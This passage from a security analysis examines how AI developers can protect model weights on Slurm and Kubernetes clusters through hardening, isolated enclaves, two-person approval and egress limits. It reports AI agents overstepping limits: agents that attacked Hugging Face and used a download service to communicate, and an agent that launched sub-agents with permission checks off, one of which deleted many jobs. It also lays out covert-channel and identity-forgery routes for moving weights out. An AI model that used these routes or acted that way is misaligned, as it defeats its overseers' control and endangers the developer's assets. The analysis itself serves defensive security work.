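File permissions took more work, because Linux normally leaves them to each file's owner. At Lincoln, every user's default group contains only that user. Root owns the top level of each home directory, which prevents the user from opening it to others. Users who want to share files need an approved project group, and a data steward, usually the project's leader, decides who joins. The laboratory modified the Linux kernel so that ordinary users can't make a file accessible to everyone or share it with a group they don't belong to. It also contributed a change to the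 Lustre parallel file system so that it would apply the same rule.

Support staff can relax this rule to publish software, datasets and AI models to all users, which is convenient for open-weight models. If a model were secret, one support worker's mistake could give every account a readable copy, so a frontier developer would have to restrict the tool much more tightly.

Lincoln's user-based firewall controls connections between programs by checking who owns the program at each end. A conventional firewall decides according to the machines and the kind of service involved, which is little help when a researcher has just written the service. When someone tries to open a connection through Lincoln's firewall, the receiving machine queries the sending machine for the user responsible and looks up the owner of its own program. It allows the connection if they are the same person, or if the connecting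 user belongs to the receiving program's main group.

GPUs need separate treatment because they don't record who owns the data in their memory or clear it between jobs. Lincoln makes each GPU visible only to its assigned user. When the job ends, Slurm runs a script that clears the GPU using the manufacturer's procedure. This prevents the next user from recovering a fragment of a model.

### Accidental leakage and deliberate theft

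Prout and colleagues write that their measures greatly reduce opportunities for "accidental data leakage between users", but they list three remaining gaps. These gaps are minor if users only make mistakes, but they matter more if two accounts deliberately work together.

In shared directories such as /tmp, users can still see the names of one another's files. A name may accidentally reveal what a project is about, and two accounts could use names to exchange messages. A Linux file name can usually hold 255 bytes, which is enough for a password, but copying a 1-terabyte model this way would take about 4 billion files. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had made a message board out of a service for downloading software, so they could probably have used file names to communicate too.

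Abstract sockets are another gap. This Linux feature lets programs on one machine communicate without creating a file, so there are no file permissions to keep other users out. Because Lincoln gives each compute node to one user at a time, the gap matters mainly on login nodes and other shared machines.

Direct communication over InfiniBand, a fast network used in many clusters, is the most worrying gap for model weights. Most programs that use remote direct memory access (RDMA) first open an ordinary connection to set it up, and the user-based firewall can refuse that connection. But a program can use InfiniBand's own connection manager, which the firewall doesn't cover. Two cooperating accounts could then move a whole model between nodes quickly. Reading from a program that isn't cooperating would be harder, because RDMA requires a key to that program's memory.

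Even without these gaps, a stolen account could be enough to take the model. Prout and colleagues say their measures confine the damage from misbehaving code to the account that ran it, which is a very good result on a general research cluster. But user 5012 can read the model's checkpoints, so code running under her account can copy them. Lincoln's measures do almost nothing to stop her if she turns malicious, or to stop a thief who has her login.

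Lincoln's measures also can't separate AI agents that share an account. If a researcher starts a thousand agents under her own account, the firewall treats all their connections as hers and allows them. A developer could give each agent its own account, with access to only the files its task requires. That would make the measures considerably more useful, but the developer would have to manage a very large number of accounts and groups. Prout and colleagues criticize older systems for enforcing separation only between a few broad categories, which doesn't scale to tens of thousands of users and project groups.

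Most of the protection fails once an attacker has root on a node. The attacker can then see every process there and skip the script that clears the GPUs. They can also defeat the firewall by giving a false identity, because it relies on the sending machine to report who is making the connection. MUNGE and the parallel file system also depend on nodes reporting identities truthfully.

Reserving nodes for one user helps here, because an attacker who exploits a kernel flaw on a node running only his own jobs won't find anyone else's program in its memory. But the node still has the shared authentication key. He can use it to forge a job in user 5012's name, and Lincoln's rules will treat that job as hers.

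### Stronger protection inside Slurm

Lincoln's measures mostly concern the system around Slurm. Newer versions of Slurm also let administrators strengthen the communication between its own parts.

Replacing MUNGE with Slurm's own authentication removes a separate service and any flaws particular to it, and makes keys easier to replace. But SchedMD's documentation for version 25.11.2 still requires a shared key on every host, so an attacker with root on a compute node remains a danger.

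Slurm can also encrypt its messages with TLS, the protocol that protects ordinary web traffic. According to SchedMD's *TLS*, this applies to internal Slurm communications, such as those between the controller and the accounting database. The encryption doesn't cover the results that a training program exchanges over RDMA or the checkpoints it writes to storage, so a developer would have to protect those separately.

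With TLS on, the controller and each compute node have a certificate, a file that proves a machine's identity. Administrators can install the nodes' certificates by hand or let the controller issue them. *TLS Certificate Manager*, SchedMD's guide to the automatic method, describes how each node gets a unique secret token and sends it with its certificate request. The controller checks the token against a list before signing the certificate. The node handles no requests until it has its certificate.

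This improves on a key that is the same on every machine, because it makes it harder for a rogue machine to pose as a compute node, or for one node to pose as another. But an attacker with root on a genuine node can use that node's certificate. Slurm also still relies on the shared key to identify users, so a forged request works just as well when it is encrypted.

A site also has to set up the automatic method carefully, supplying its own scripts for checking tokens and signing certificates. SchedMD warns that its example scripts are not for production use. In one of them, Slurm's own account holds the key that signs certificates, which SchedMD advises against in production. An attacker who took over that account could certify any machine.

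The certificate manager first appeared in Slurm 25.05, and SchedMD fixed "many issues" with it in a July 2025 update. That September, Shamov, a specialist at the University of Manitoba, reported errors with PMIx after turning on TLS, in *How to make TLS and PMIx v4 work together?* PMIx is software that helps the processes of a parallel job find one another. One site's difficulty is weak evidence about Slurm today, but a developer should test encryption at full scale before relying on it for a long training run.

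SchedMD is still making smaller security improvements to Slurm, gradually removing some of the old trust between machines. According to SchedMD's *Release Notes for Slurm 25.11*, administrators can now stop the controller and the nodes from handling web requests, which leaves an attacker with less to probe. SchedMD's *Changes in 26.05.0rc1* lists a change in version 26.05, announced in May (Garey, 2026), that makes the controller refuse a status reply from the wrong node. This minor fix suggests that earlier versions accepted such replies.

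A developer also has to keep up with these releases. According to SchedMD's *Slurm CUG 2026* (2026), a major version comes out every six months and is supported for 18 months. Security fixes go to all supported versions, so a cluster must upgrade at least every 18 months to keep receiving them.

### Storage credentials and root-run scripts

If Lustre requires Kerberos credentials, an attacker with root on one node can no longer read user 5012's files just by claiming her user number. But batch jobs often start when their owners are asleep and run for weeks, while Kerberos credentials usually expire within a day or so, so some service has to store or renew her credentials.

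The security of this arrangement depends heavily on how that service decides which jobs get her credentials. Suppose the attacker uses a stolen Slurm key to submit a job in her name. If the service gives her credentials to every job with her user number, the forged job will get them and the attacker can read the checkpoints. The service needs proof of her approval that the attacker can't forge with the Slurm key, such as a separate signature she makes when she submits the job. Even then, an attacker with root on a node running her genuine job can use the credentials there.

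Slurm's administrative scripts carry a different risk. Slurm can run them as root on a node before and after each job, and Lincoln uses one to clear GPUs. Such a script has full control of a machine that has just run an untrusted program. If the script relies on a file or setting that the user can change, the user may be able to misuse it. Administrators can reduce the risk by removing scripts they don't need, running others from accounts with fewer privileges, and making scripts ignore anything the user supplies. They probably can't eliminate root-run scripts, because resetting hardware often requires root.

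### Which attackers does each measure stop?

The table compares the measures against four people: a careless user, a hostile user who controls an ordinary account outside the model's project group, an attacker with root on one compute node, and a dishonest administrator of the whole cluster.

| Measure | Careless user | Hostile user | Root on one node | Administrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden processes and job details | Prevents many leaks | Makes targets harder to find | No protection on that node | None |
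| One user per node, with login only there | Prevents interference | Keeps the attacker away from other users' running jobs | Leaves less to steal on the node, but doesn't protect the shared key | None |
| Enforced file permissions | Prevents accidental sharing | Strong protection for files | Root can pose as the owner | None |
| User-based firewall | Prevents mistaken connections | Covers most traffic, but not direct InfiniBand | Root can give a false identity | None |
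| GPU clearing | Removes leftover data | Removes leftover data | Root can skip it | None |
| Slurm's own authentication | No effect | Avoids flaws in MUNGE | The shared key is still there, though easier to replace | None |
| Encrypted Slurm traffic | No effect | Prevents eavesdropping on Slurm's messages | Makes it harder to pose as another node | None |
| Storage credentials for each user | Little effect | Blocks false user numbers | Protects users whose credentials aren't on the node | Little, if the administrator also runs the login service |
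| Fewer root-run scripts | Reduces damaging mistakes | Removes some ways to gain root | None | None |

Hardening is most useful against the first two. It makes the system enforce many of the access limits that academic clusters trust users to respect. A developer should adopt most of these measures even if it also isolates its weights, because they take fairly little effort and slow an attacker's exploration.

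None of these measures does much against administrators, who install them and can remove them. RAND's rule that at least two people must approve changes to sensitive code is more relevant to that threat, and a developer can apply it with any scheduler.

### What hardening costs

Prout and colleagues say, based on their experience of running the system, that hidden processes and private job listings do not reduce performance. This is plausible, because these protections change what users can see and not how their calculations run. But the 2024 paper contains no measurements of how the full set of protections affects a large training run.

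An older paper, *MIT SuperCloud Portal Workspace* (Prout, Arcand and colleagues, 2017), measured the delay added by one part of the system, a portal that checked the user's identity and applied the firewall's rules. Jupyter Notebook, a tool for writing and running code in a web browser, took 3.43 seconds to load over a direct connection and 4.49 seconds through the portal. Users said the 31% increase, about one second, was acceptable.

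Those figures include the work of passing web pages through the portal, so they probably overstate the firewall's own overhead. The firewall checks only new connections and leaves established ones to a standard Linux mechanism. An extra second at the start would barely slow a training program that keeps its connections open for two weeks, but such delays might noticeably slow a program that constantly opens new ones.

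The best-known figure, a 15 to 40% slowdown from the patches for Spectre and Meltdown, is out of date. Prout and his colleagues measured it in 2018, on the processors and patches of that time. Making a two-week run 15% longer would add about 50 hours, and making it 40% longer would add more than five days. Some operators chose to run without the patches. But the figure doesn't show how much hiding processes or enforcing file permissions slows a system today.

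Reserving each node for one user wastes capacity but doesn't slow programs down. If a researcher runs a single one-GPU job on an eight-GPU machine, the other seven GPUs sit idle. The 64-node training job wastes nothing because it uses its nodes fully. The burden therefore falls on people running small experiments, and Lincoln reduces it by letting each user fill a node with several jobs.

Encrypting all traffic between nodes would slow communication down much more. Prout and colleagues reject IPsec, a standard way to do this, because it adds significant overhead and prevents network cards from using many of their built-in features for speeding up transfers. Delays are especially unwelcome in training, where thousands of GPUs may be waiting for one another's results.

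Hardening makes extra work for staff. Lincoln's file rules depend on a modified kernel, and administrators must check that the modifications still work whenever they install a new one. That could delay urgent updates like those EGI kept requesting in the spring of 2026. Prout and colleagues acknowledge that users may find the approval of project groups bureaucratic, but see it as a chance to teach them the rules for handling data. At a company where researchers are racing to finish a model, some may avoid the approval process by keeping a convenient copy elsewhere.

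### What NIST's security overlay covers

NIST's overlay for high-performance computing is the closest thing to an official checklist for this kind of hardening. The public draft, *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay* (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2025), starts with the 287 controls in NIST's moderate baseline, adds one on the number of sessions a user may have open at once, and adapts 60 of the total to supercomputers. The final version, published under the same title (NIST, 2026), keeps the baseline and the number of adapted controls.

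Several of the draft overlay's recommendations match Lincoln's practice. Users should be able to reach only the compute nodes that the scheduler has assigned to them, and the centre should clear GPUs before giving them to another user. Prout and Reuther of Lincoln Laboratory co-wrote the overlay, so the agreement isn't independent confirmation. The draft also advises administrators to run ordinary jobs from a separate account, not as root.

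Other parts of the draft make concessions to speed and convenience. Guo and colleagues accept that encrypting traffic inside the cluster may not be practical yet and suggest private networks instead. They require a second login factor at the entrance but let users move between nodes without entering it again. Changing identity should require the second factor again, although an attacker who forges 5012's identity with the Slurm key would bypass that check. They also note that centres often let logins last indefinitely, because an interruption could ruin a long session.

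These are sensible choices for a research centre. The draft's advice on logging is less suitable for a cluster with secret weights. It gives the highest priority to logs from the management zone, followed by the access zone, and the lowest to the storage and compute zones, where a thief copying a checkpoint would leave most of the evidence. Recording every file operation might well use too many resources, but a developer could record every attempt to read the checkpoint directories.

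The draft doesn't fully solve patching during a long run either. Guo and colleagues recognize that some jobs last longer than an organisation's deadline for installing fixes, but say only that these jobs need special handling. They add that a system serving several tenants may need its own overlay.

### Does NIST consider this enough for AI?

NIST treats high-performance computing practice as a foundation for AI security but doesn't consider it sufficient. Guo and Tomlinson wrote NIST's July draft on AI data centres to find what the earlier guidance had left out. They conclude that these centres still lack established security standards, guidelines and best practices of their own.

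Their draft assumes the people and programs inside are less trustworthy. It counts autonomous AI agents as insiders, alongside employees, contractors and administrators. It also describes a "trust dilemma" in shared data centres, where users want to keep their data private, model owners want to protect their weights, and the operator has to protect the machines from both groups' programs. A conventional Slurm cluster largely avoids this dilemma by relying on everyone to trust the operator and one another.

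Guo and Tomlinson also point out threats below the operating system. Servers have a small management processor that lets administrators restart and reconfigure them remotely, even when Linux isn't running. An attacker who takes over this processor, or the software that starts the machine, may keep control after someone reinstalls the operating system. Lincoln's measures would offer little protection against such an attack, since Linux enforces nearly all of them.

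One of the draft's main recommendations is zero trust, which requires every user, device and program to prove its identity and permissions continually, wherever it is in the network. This is almost the opposite of the cooperative-user model. Guo and Tomlinson write that zero trust prevents an attacker from stealing a model even if one component is compromised. That seems too optimistic for training, because the compromised component may be a node that legitimately holds part of the weights, and a program there can have every permission it needs.

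Confidential computing is more relevant to that case. It keeps data in a protected part of the hardware that even the operating system and the data centre's operator can't read. If a developer could make it work for an entire training run, root access to a node would no longer automatically expose the weights in that node's memory. Guo and Tomlinson recommend the technology but don't measure its overhead across thousands of GPUs or explain how researchers would use debugging tools that require access to the model's internals.

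They also recommend that a person give final approval to critical actions. Their example is releasing a model into production, where approval might stop staff from accidentally deploying the wrong version. A developer could also require approval for copying a full set of weights. Approving every checkpoint that a training job reads or writes would be impractical, so someone would have to approve the whole job in advance and then trust the machines it runs on.

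## Can the weights be fenced off while the scheduler stays?

Approving a training job in advance and then trusting the machines is much easier to justify if nothing else runs on them. A developer can leave Slurm mostly unchanged, move the secret weights to a dedicated cluster and give very few people access to it.

The case for keeping Slurm and protecting the weights separately is stronger than Slurm's weaknesses might suggest. Slurm's assumption that users cooperate fails on a shared research cluster, where some accounts may be hostile, but it may be nearly accurate on a cluster that runs one training program for a team of twenty. There are no other groups' jobs to spy on, and a forged MUNGE credential gains an attacker little if every job runs under one account that can read the checkpoints anyway. The developer also keeps Slurm's job placement and automatic restarts, along with engineers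 who already know how to run it.

Most of the benefit comes from having fewer accounts. At the invented theft rate of 0.1% per account per year, cutting the number of accounts from a thousand to twenty lowers the yearly chance that at least one is stolen from 63% to 2%. A company can also screen twenty people far more carefully than a thousand.

But those twenty people may run AI agents there too. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's reading of that report, says an Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start sub-agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of these deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic's monitoring covered neither the employee's use of AI nor the sub-agents, so the company found out only because the jobs were missing. Anthropic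 believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to confirm this. It has since added controls that would very likely have blocked the sub-agents. Even so, limiting access to a few trusted people doesn't guarantee cooperative users if each of them can start agents inside the cluster.

### A cluster for one workload

A careful version of this design combines measures that RAND recommends with some that Anthropic already uses. It starts by giving the new cluster its own Slurm controller, accounting database, authentication key and parallel file system. No node belongs to both clusters, and no research machine can mount the new storage. An attacker who gains root on a research node can still copy the research cluster's key and forge any identity there, but the new cluster's controller will reject their requests.

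The researcher with user ID 5012 has no login on the new cluster. She develops her program on the research cluster, using a small model that isn't worth stealing, and sends the finished code to a submission service. The service accepts only code that a second person has reviewed, and it checks a digital signature to confirm that the code hasn't changed since the review. Kubernetes has a built-in stage for such checks, called admission control. The service then submits the job to Slurm under an account that belongs to the training run rather than to a person. Someone who steals the researcher's account can therefore only propose code.

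Two people also have to approve the run itself, including the version of the code, the data it uses, the checkpoints it may read and the number of nodes. Their approval must cover restarts, because hardware fails at all hours and Slurm automatically requeues the interrupted job. If every restart needed two signatures, thousands of GPUs would sit idle until the approvers were available. A job can therefore restart with the same signed code without new approval, but any change to the code goes back to review.

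Sooner or later the program will hang in a way the logs don't explain. An engineer then requests access to particular nodes for perhaps two hours. A colleague approves the request, and the system records the session and ends it on time. Many faults, such as a deadlock between nodes, also occur when the weights are random numbers, so engineers can often investigate them without access to the real weights. When they can't, the engineer gets, for two hours, roughly the same access that every member of the project group had permanently on the old cluster.

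Nevo, the first-named author of RAND's report on securing weights, supports this general approach in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*. Nevo wants every interface to the weights, including those that insiders use, to resist theft and changes by one person acting alone. The most flexible kinds of access would be possible only on an isolated network.

However, Slurm itself doesn't check whether a job has been reviewed. Its controller accepts any request with a valid credential. The review still controls what enters the cluster through the submission service, but an attacker with root on one of its nodes can use the shared key to send an unreviewed job directly to the controller.

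Even a data centre with one owner and one purpose is hard to secure internally. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a study of such centres by the think tank FAI, explains that most traffic in a training cluster flows between its own machines, in volumes that make ordinary inspection and segmentation much less useful. A break-in to the management systems can spread across the whole cluster. FAI recommends giving those systems the highest level of protection and treating checkpoint storage as highly privileged.

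### HPE's separate Slurm for each tenant

Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), which makes Cray supercomputers, already sells something like part of this design. HPE's *Example Workflow* explains how to divide one machine among several tenants, each with its own nodes, Slurm controller, accounting database and MUNGE key. A key stolen from one tenant doesn't work on another. Each copy of Slurm has information only about its own nodes, so it can't reveal other tenants' jobs.

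The tenants still share one management system, built on Kubernetes, that creates and runs all their Slurm controllers, so whoever controls it controls every tenant. They also share the fast network, where separate blocks of identification numbers keep their traffic apart. Administrators have to assign these blocks by hand and make sure they don't overlap. In HPE's example with two tenants, one block starts 100 numbers later than it needs to, apparently because of a typo. The gap is harmless, but an error in the other direction would make the blocks overlap. HPE's instructions also don't cover giving each tenant a separate parallel file system, which a developer with secret checkpoints would certainly need.

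*Software-defined Multi-tenancy on HPE Cray EX Supercomputers* (Duckworth, Gavirangaswamy et al.) distinguishes "hard" multi-tenancy, which strictly isolates tenants, from "soft" multi-tenancy, which is meant mainly to prevent accidents and keep the system flexible. HPE chose to start with the soft kind and add stronger isolation in stages, so its starting design was not meant to stop a determined attacker. It assumes that tenants cooperate, just as batch schedulers assume that users do. That would be a reasonable way to keep two research teams from interfering with each other, but a poor way to protect a flagship model from a hostile agent elsewhere on the same machine.

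A developer should copy the approval process that Duckworth and his colleagues planned for configuration changes. A tenant's administrator would propose a change, an administrator of the whole system would approve it, and an automated pipeline would test and apply it. On a cluster that holds model weights, this would prevent a single administrator from quietly changing the rules.

They also planned to cut the power to nodes as they move between tenants, so that nothing remains in memory. This doesn't remove malicious firmware, the low-level software stored in the hardware, so a node lent from the weight cluster to researchers during a quiet week could come back compromised. A cautious developer would leave those nodes idle, and with GPUs this expensive, the idle time may be the largest cost of a dedicated cluster.

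### The SL5 weight enclave

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft from the group Thiergart helps lead, is the most demanding published design for fencing off the weights. It is meant to defend against operations comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. The design starts with a network that has no connection to the outside world. Within that network, weight enclaves hold the systems that need direct access to protected models for training, inference, fine-tuning or studying a model's internals. Everything else, including experiments that AI models design and run themselves, stays on the same network but outside the enclaves.

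Only tested and signed code may run in an enclave, and interactive coding environments are forbidden. Two people must authorize operations on the weights, at least one of them from the most thoroughly vetted group of staff. Hardware limits how fast data can leave. Each enclave occupies a single facility, and no network may connect one enclave directly to another, so any transfer too large for the outbound limit has to travel on encrypted disks.

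Slurm would need considerable changes to work under these rules. A Slurm job is usually a shell script, which can call any program on the node, so the developer would have to review and sign the script and its settings along with the training code. Researchers could no longer use Slurm to open an interactive session. Slurm and the scripts it runs as root would count as software with access to the weights, and each upgrade would have to be tested and signed again. Every enclave would need its own controller, which could not run a job across two sites in the usual way.

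Thiergart and colleagues don't want the developer to rely on the node's operating system either. They require GPUs and other AI processors to check the signature on every piece of code and to block the host machine from accessing their memory, even if an attacker fully controls the host. This is a strict form of confidential computing. If it worked, it would matter much less that Slurm's program on each node runs as root. A compromised scheduler could still cancel or disrupt jobs, but it couldn't read the model.

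Current hardware falls short of this. The memory isolation in NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs depends on a protected environment in the node's main processor, and commercial designs aren't built to resist physical attack. Requiring signed code may not be enough either, because an attacker might combine several approved operations into one that leaks data. The processor could check that operations run in an approved order, or the developer could merge them into larger units and verify that each is safe. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether either method is practical for training or for studying a model's internals.

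For now, a developer that runs Slurm in an enclave still has to trust the operating system on each node. Current best practice doesn't reach SL5, according to *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, a page by the Institute for Security and Technology, which hosts the group. The institute expects that, without a deliberate effort, companies will automate AI research before they reach that level of security.

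### OpenAI's changes of August 2026

Adding isolation to clusters already in use can disrupt research, as it did at OpenAI. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, the company stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a more limited way to execute code fairly quickly, then examined each workload to decide whether it could resume.

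On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) set out the new rules. Any workload that executes model-written or other untrusted code needs a stronger sandbox, as does any software that an attacker could take over through the model outputs it processes. OpenAI redesigned its network controls so that breaking into one workload or supporting service would not be enough to reach the internet or another internal network. It also removed shared services that might be vulnerable and reduced standing privileges, which are permissions that accounts hold even when they don't need them.

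Removing shared services was a sensible priority, because the July agents had used one to communicate and get out. OpenAI doesn't mention replacing its scheduler. It chose to rebuild what surrounds the jobs. Keeping Slurm behind a fence is the same strategy, though OpenAI uses Kubernetes.

The changes delayed OpenAI's work. The company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. (In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earned a good score.) Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 18 August, and many workloads for its Astra models could not resume until staff had moved them to the new environments. OpenAI prioritized safety and alignment work. Before this announcement, members of its technical staff had told a security conference in early August that the company was slowing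 down testing while it upgraded its security, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

Isolation caused only part of the delay. OpenAI was also testing its safeguards, collecting more evidence that its models were aligned, and expanding its monitoring, which uses about 20% as much computing power as the inference it covers. It hasn't published how much each contributed to the delay. A developer that separated its clusters from the start would probably lose less time, since it wouldn't have to interrupt work that relied on connected clusters.

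OpenAI's sandboxes also protect the rest of the cluster from untrusted code, whereas the SL5 enclaves protect the weights from the rest of the cluster. A model that writes and runs code needs both. Its weights stay in the enclave, its code runs in a sandbox outside, and only text passes between them.

### How fast can the weights leave?

The large size of the weights helps the defender, because most of what legitimately leaves a training cluster is much smaller. A model with one trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), each stored in two bytes, takes up 2 TB, or 16 trillion bits. Copying it out over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection would take a thief at least 1,600 seconds, or about 27 minutes.

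If the thief first rounds each parameter from two bytes (16 bits) to 4 bits, the file shrinks to 0.5 TB and every transfer time falls to a quarter.

| Limit on all outgoing data | Full model, 2 TB | Four-bit version, 0.5 TB |
|---|---|---|
| 10 Gbit/s | 27 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 100 Mbit/s | 44 hours | 11 hours |
| 1 Mbit/s | 185 days | 46 days |
| 25 kbit/s | 20 years | 5 years |

The bottom row is roughly the rate RAND suggests for SL4, which would let out data equal to 5% of the weights' size in a year. That rate is less than half the speed of a 1990s dial-up modem.

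How much a limit protects the weights depends on how quickly somebody notices and stops the theft. At 100 Mbit/s, a thief who starts at 6 p.m. on Friday has the four-bit version by 5 a.m. on Saturday and the full model by Sunday afternoon. The alleged Tianjin theft lasted about six months, roughly long enough to remove the full 2 TB at 1 Mbit/s. If a tenth of the file is enough, as RAND assumes, a 1 Mbit/s limit protects the full-size version for less than three weeks.

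A checkpoint may be several times as large as the weights alone if it includes the optimizer's state, but a thief can leave the optimizer's state behind. Developers should therefore base the limit on the size of the smallest version still worth stealing.

Ordinary traffic also makes a low limit hard to keep. If each of 10,000 nodes sends out one kilobyte of logs per second, the logs alone use 80 Mbit/s. The developer would have to collect and summarize the logs inside the fence, on machines that the training nodes can't alter.

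Anthropic announced "preliminary" egress bandwidth controls in May 2025, among more than 100 security measures for Claude Opus 4. It hoped eventually to set the limits low enough that even a thief who had taken over much of the company's systems would have great difficulty removing the weights before someone noticed. The work also helped the company by requiring it to find out what data was leaving its systems and why.

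By February 2026, Anthropic was describing the controls more modestly, as making attempts to steal multi-terabyte weights slower and easier to detect. According to ai.rud.is, the controls were still in place in August, as one of ten measures in that month's risk report. Anthropic removed its caveats about six of the ten from the public version without identifying which six. It has not given the speed limit in any of these accounts, so outsiders can't tell which row of the table is closest.

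Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) describes a broader programme that began in April. The company set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default, reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to weights, and retired some shared internal services. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and most teams had met their targets by early summer. Staff have to approve each route out of a cluster that blocks traffic by default, but a thief can use an approved route, so a speed limit is still necessary.

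### Research that needs the weights

Some researchers need to look inside the model to do their work. Suppose one of them wants to record what happens in a 100-layer model as it reads, and each layer produces 16,384 two-byte numbers for every token (a word or piece of a word). That is about 3.3 megabytes per token, which would take 26 seconds to leave the cluster at 1 Mbit/s, so the analysis has to happen inside the cluster.

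Thiergart and colleagues allow it there but forbid interactive coding, although much of this research is done that way. A researcher who tries twenty small variations in an afternoon can't wait for twenty reviews. She could get approval for one general tool and then change its settings freely. But the more the tool can do, the more likely it is to contain a way of extracting the weights. RAND identified the same problem with functions that look harmless. AI reviewers could shorten the wait, although Thiergart and colleagues warn of code written specifically to deceive such reviewers.

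For most projects, the practical compromise is to explore on a smaller or older model outside the fence and bring only the finished experiment inside. This works badly for people studying behaviour that appears only in the newest model, who are often trying to find out whether it is safe. For that reason, OpenAI's decision to move safety work to its new environments first seems right.

### Getting checkpoints to the inference servers

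To earn money from a model, the developer has to copy it from the training cluster to the servers that answer customers' requests. A 1 Mbit/s connection is too slow for that, but a 2 TB model fits on one drive, so encrypted disks would work for occasional releases.

Reinforcement learning is harder because the inference servers need updated weights throughout training, so they have to be inside the same enclave as the training job. Spreading one run over several sites may be impossible under the SL5 rules. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that sites could exchange updates once a day on disks.

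Servers that serve customers also can't have a very low outbound limit. At a million tokens a second and about four bytes per token, the answers alone need 32 Mbit/s. A thief using all of that capacity would have the full model in less than six days. Thiergart and colleagues suggest sending out less, for example by returning only the answer without the model's reasoning. They acknowledge that the method assumes the model is much larger than the outputs that have to leave, and that a developer needs other controls where it isn't.

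Every inference site holds another copy of the weights. In February, Anthropic listed Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds among the places where it served its main models. The cloud providers' own systems partly enforce Anthropic's restrictions on where staff can store weights, so the providers are inside the security boundary too. The forum post *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* points out that Anthropic had promised to resist corporate espionage teams, which would include any at those three companies. The post doesn't show that any of them has tried to steal the weights. A dedicated Slurm cluster for training doesn't protect the copies elsewhere, and a thief can target whichever copy is easiest to reach.

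### The insider inside the fence

Even in a small group of trusted people, one person may become dishonest. On the dedicated cluster, a dishonest researcher has to get harmful code past a reviewer, and a dishonest administrator has to get a change past a colleague. Both are much harder than copying a file. But reviewers get tired and tend to trust people they work with every day, and a leak hidden in thousands of lines of training code may look like an ordinary mistake.

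Temporary access for debugging is a particular risk. In May 2025, Anthropic's security standard already did not cover insiders such as an engineer who asks for two hours on a training node. According to ai.rud.is, the August 2026 report still excludes sophisticated insiders, along with state attackers using previously unknown flaws, and Anthropic says no frontier developer currently offers that much protection.

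The outbound limit restricts even this engineer if the data has to leave over the network, but it doesn't stop someone from carrying out a disk. SL5 facilities would therefore require two fully vetted people present at all times, a constant escort for everyone else, and interlocking doors at every entrance. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether a private company can vet people well enough for this, and suggest that governments may have to help.

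Two-person approval also depends on two independent judgements. If one copy of an AI model writes the training code and another reviews it, both may miss the same flaw or pursue the same unwanted goal. At least one approver should be a person with enough time to read the code.

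## Is Kubernetes or an in-house scheduler safer?

A developer's third option is to replace Slurm, either with Kubernetes, which OpenAI and Anthropic run, or with its own scheduler, as Google and Meta wrote for themselves. Kubernetes removes one of Slurm's worst weaknesses, the shared key that lets root on any node forge a request from any user. It offers much less protection against a stolen researcher account, and a careless setup can leave checkpoints easier to reach than under Slurm.

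### The same job on both systems

When a user submits a job to a Slurm cluster, the controller accepts her user ID because her credential was made with the right key. The job has no identity of its own, so it can read whatever she can.

On Kubernetes, she sends the request to the API server, the central program through which people and software control the cluster. Her request describes a pod, one or more containers that run together on a node. It also specifies a namespace, a section of the cluster with its own permissions.

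| Stage | Slurm | Kubernetes |
|---|---|---|
| Proving who is asking | A credential made with the cluster's shared key | A login to the API server |
| Permission to run | Access to a partition | A role that lets her create workloads in that namespace |
| Checks on the job | Limits on size, time and users | Admission control, which can refuse or change the request |
| Identity of the running program | Her user number | A service account, which belongs to the workload |
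| Access to the checkpoint | File permissions for her user number | A storage volume attached to the pod |
| Record | An accounting entry in her name | An audit log of requests to the API server |

A service account can let a training job read a checkpoint that the researcher can't open herself. But according to Kubernetes' *Role Based Access Control Good Practices*, anyone who can create pods in a namespace also gains access to its storage volumes, its Secrets (stored passwords and keys), and the powers of every service account there. If 5012 can start jobs in the namespace that holds the checkpoint, she or a thief using her account can start one that copies it. The namespace then protects the weights about as well as a Slurm project group does. The Kubernetes developers consider boundaries inside a namespace weak and recommend separate namespaces for resources that need different levels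 of trust.

Admission control can narrow this access. For example, a developer could reject any pod in the checkpoint's namespace that doesn't run a signed program. Kubernetes also has three built-in security levels for pods. Privileged sets no limits, Baseline blocks known ways to gain extra privileges, and Restricted is the strictest.

Even the Restricted policy in Kubernetes leaves a gap that matters on a research cluster. The Kubernetes security documentation shows that the policy forbids a container to run as root but accepts any other user number. Suppose pods mount a parallel file system that relies on those numbers to control access, and a researcher's number is 5012. A colleague could then request a pod that runs as 5012 and read her files without gaining root. Slurm doesn't let ordinary users choose which user number their jobs run as. A developer who notices the gap in Kubernetes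 can close it with one more admission rule, or by attaching only part of the storage to each namespace.

The Kubernetes audit log would record that 5012 created a pod with the checkpoint volume attached, but not that the pod then read 2 TB and sent it elsewhere. Kubernetes therefore needs storage logs and an egress limit as much as Slurm does.

### What root on one node can reach

Each Kubernetes node runs a program called the kubelet, which does roughly the same job as Slurm's slurmd. Every kubelet normally has its own credential, which names its node. Kubernetes' *Using Node Authorization* explains that the API server can use this name to restrict the kubelet to Secrets and storage volumes that belong to pods on its node. An additional setting stops the kubelet from modifying other nodes or their pods.

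Up to version 1.6 of Kubernetes, any kubelet could read every Secret in the cluster and change pods on other machines, so one compromised node could endanger all the others, much as it can on a Slurm cluster today. The developers have since changed the design, which suggests that a scheduler can replace its early trust model without a complete rewrite.

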